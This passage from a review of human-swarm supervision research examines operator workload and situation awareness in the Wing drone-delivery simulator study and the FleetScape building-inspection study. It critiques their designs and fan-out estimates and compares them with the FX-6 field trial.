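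Neither experiment included a swarm commander's main work, which is deciding what the robots should do and handling their failures. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of the monitoring in their task, leaving the operator to give orders and deal with new problems.

### Wing's delivery pilots

Wing, a drone delivery company, already routinely divides work this way. Software assigns the orders and flies the drones, while a pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pilot's job gets harder with more drones in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. The lead author, Julie Adams, also led the FX-6 workload study.

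Six of Wing's trained pilots supervised simulated deliveries over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, an average of about 30 drones were in the air. Three pilots had drones from 10 launch sites, called nests, and the other three from 24. In the second session, all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones, with a maximum of 96.

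Each session had three quiet ten-minute periods, one with a crewed aircraft nearby, one with two and one in which the weather turned bad. The pilots were supposed to pause deliveries only for the weather. They wore much the same sensors as the FX-6 commanders, with the important addition of an eye tracker. The newer algorithm could also use data from their forearm bands.

| | 10 nests, 27 drones | 24 nests, 31 drones | 24 nests, 76 drones |
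|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sensor-based workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Self-rated workload | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Sensor-based workload hardly changed and stayed well below the overload limit of 60. The self-ratings were very low, with a score of 18.4 corresponding to an average rating of about 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

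That claim is too strong, because every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice with the same displays and similar events. Many said the start of the first session had been harder because they didn't know what to expect. If practice lowered workload while the extra drones raised it, the two effects could have cancelled out. If four pilots had started with the small fleet and two with the large one, the sample would still have been tiny, but the researchers could have looked for an effect of practice.

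The flat result is still plausible for this job, because a pilot who pauses deliveries does so for the whole system, whether it has 30 drones in the air or 76. The pilots also supervised the airspace more than the drones. With more drones in the air, the share of their glances at the display of crewed aircraft rose from about 45% to 54%, and the share at the display of their own fleet fell slightly.

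#### An easy test of awareness

Unlike the FX-6 study, this one tested situation awareness. In each ten-minute period, the researchers asked the pilots which nearby aircraft they considered the most erratic, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether they expected its "operability" to change in the next two minutes.

A pilot could score well without knowing much. In four of the six periods, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the traffic display as the most erratic, and in five, "no" was the right answer to both predictions. A pilot who always named an aircraft on the display and always said no would therefore have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions (78%) correctly. None of the questions was about an individual delivery drone.

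The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In the first session, four of the six pilots answered a question wrongly because they still had not paused deliveries more than two minutes after the bad weather appeared, even though they had only about 30 drones and a light workload. They generally did better in the second session, when they had more drones but had already missed the weather once.

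#### What the scores add to FX-6

The Wing pilots' average workload score of 29 is the plain sum of the workload components, so it can't be compared directly with the FX-6 average of 47. On the Wing scale, the FX-6 average would be about 33. The newer algorithm also has different components, so 29 and 33 are only roughly comparable.

The Wing study applies its overload limit of 60 to the plain sum, whereas the FX-6 researchers applied theirs to the converted score. This supports the suspicion that the FX-6 limit was too low, but it doesn't establish the right limit for either job.

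Adams, Sanchez and colleagues also predicted the pilots' workload with IMPRINT Pro, the modelling software whose predictions had served as training labels for the FX-6 networks. The standard version adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. They replaced that rule with one in which each additional drone adds less than the one before:

workload of monitoring = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

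Here ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the prediction by about 17%, whereas the standard rule would more than double it. They chose 0.5 based partly on their experience with OFFSET.

Even so, the model predicted average workloads of 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one, both well into overload, while the sensor-based estimates were 28 to 29. The model also predicted the highest workload when two crewed aircraft were nearby, but the sensor-based estimates for that period were among the lowest. Either the model or the sensor-based method must be badly wrong about this job, and the pilots' own ratings suggest that it is the model. That also raises some doubt about the sensor-based method, because it learns what high workload looks like from the same modelling software, although the training task was different.

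The Wing project's second phase is designed to vary conditions more likely to affect the pilot, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. These may well matter more than the number of drones.

### FleetScape and the missing details

Pilots have much more to do for each drone in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). FleetScape shows a model of a city on a virtual sand table, like CCAST's interface, but its headset leaves the real room visible. Six experienced drone pilots used it to inspect five simulated buildings with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, with seven minutes for each fleet. The drones flew themselves most of the time, but the pilot had to relaunch them after charging, take over by hand when they lost GPS, and redirect them if too many were heading for the same place.

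Xu and colleagues varied the order of the fleet sizes, so practice is less likely to explain their results than those of the Wing study. They also froze the simulation three times in each run to test what the pilots knew about the mission and the drones. The totals in the last row of the table are the published average per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
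|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots' knowledge of which drones had stopped, and why, fell by about a quarter between five drones and ten. Their knowledge of the mission held up better, though one of the questions used to test it probably got easier with more drones. Pilots had to say which buildings had drones working on them, and with fifteen drones and five buildings, naming all five must often have been a good guess.

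Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can effectively supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness, but in their own scores, awareness of individual drones seems to have already suffered at ten. The lower output per drone at fifteen may have little to do with the pilots. There were only 532 points to inspect, and the larger fleet covered about 90% of them, so some drones were probably running out of useful work. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a shortage of work can lead to underestimates of fan-out.

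Total output kept rising even as the pilots knew less. Several said they rerouted individual drones to finish buildings sooner when flying five, but mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts when flying fifteen. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

At FX-6, the sensor-based workload score stayed almost flat as the swarms grew. The automation may have handled the extra work, or the commanders may have paid less attention to each robot. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because pilots in FleetScape kept the mission going while losing track of the drones.

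#### Why the limit was ten and not a hundred

Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used fan-out to estimate the best fleet size. They timed pilots in trial runs and estimated how often each drone would need them:

| Reason for attention | Time needed | How often, per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Relaunch after charging | 5 seconds | Every 526 seconds |
| Change of route | 51 seconds | Every 1,050 seconds |
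| Manual control after a GPS loss or collision warning | 38 seconds | Every 1,050 seconds |

Together, these take up about 9.4% of the pilot's time for each drone, so one pilot can handle about 10.6 drones. They call this an upper bound, because real flights would involve delays and poorer video.

Route changes and manual control account for 90% of the demand. If the drones never needed either, the pilot would spend less than 1% of their time relaunching each drone, and the same formula would give a fan-out of about 105. If the drones needed route changes but not manual control, the fan-out would be about 17. Nobody has tested FleetScape with 105 drones, and a pilot might lose track of them. But by this calculation, the same pilot with the same headset could have a fan-out of ten or a hundred depending on how often the drones needed help, so we can learn little about the pilot from either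 number.

### What each design can detect

The experiments differ from FX-6 in who took part and in what they had to do, as well as in the number of robots.

| Study | People | Vehicles | Person's job | Comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FX-6 | 2 developers | 27 to 140 real in outdoor shifts, plus simulated ones | Command a multistage mission | Not controlled |
| Kaduk and colleagues | 18 people aged 18 to 29 | 1 to 15 real, moving | Turn robots away from an edge | Random order |
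| Hunt and colleagues | 34 online participants | 4 to 24 simulated | Notice a missing drone | Planned sequences |
| Adams, Sanchez and colleagues | 6 delivery pilots | About 30 and 76 simulated | Watch airspace and weather | Larger fleet always second |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 drone pilots | 5, 10 and 15 simulated | Supervise inspections and rescue drones | Varied order |

The laboratory studies can isolate the effect of swarm size because everything else stays the same, but their tasks take seconds or minutes and their participants have never commanded a swarm. FX-6 used real robots in a full mission, with only two expert commanders and no control condition.

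These differences could bias the laboratory results in either direction. Novices probably find a growing swarm harder than a trained commander would. But a simulated drone in a seven-second clip never needs a new battery or stops responding on a roof, so the laboratory studies leave out much of the work that real robots create.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) supports the emphasis on interruptions. In its experiment, volunteers directed robots through a large language model, software that interprets written or spoken instructions. Their heart rate and skin response stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a plan alone, but signs of stress rose when part of the plan failed and the volunteer had to step in. A larger swarm would presumably require people to step in more often unless its robots were also more reliable.

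A search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no field measurements of workload for one person commanding fifty or more real vehicles. The search did not cover news reports or company publications, so armies or drone companies may have made such measurements since FX-6. Wing is well placed to make them because its pilots already supervise real fleets and its simulator study provides a baseline.
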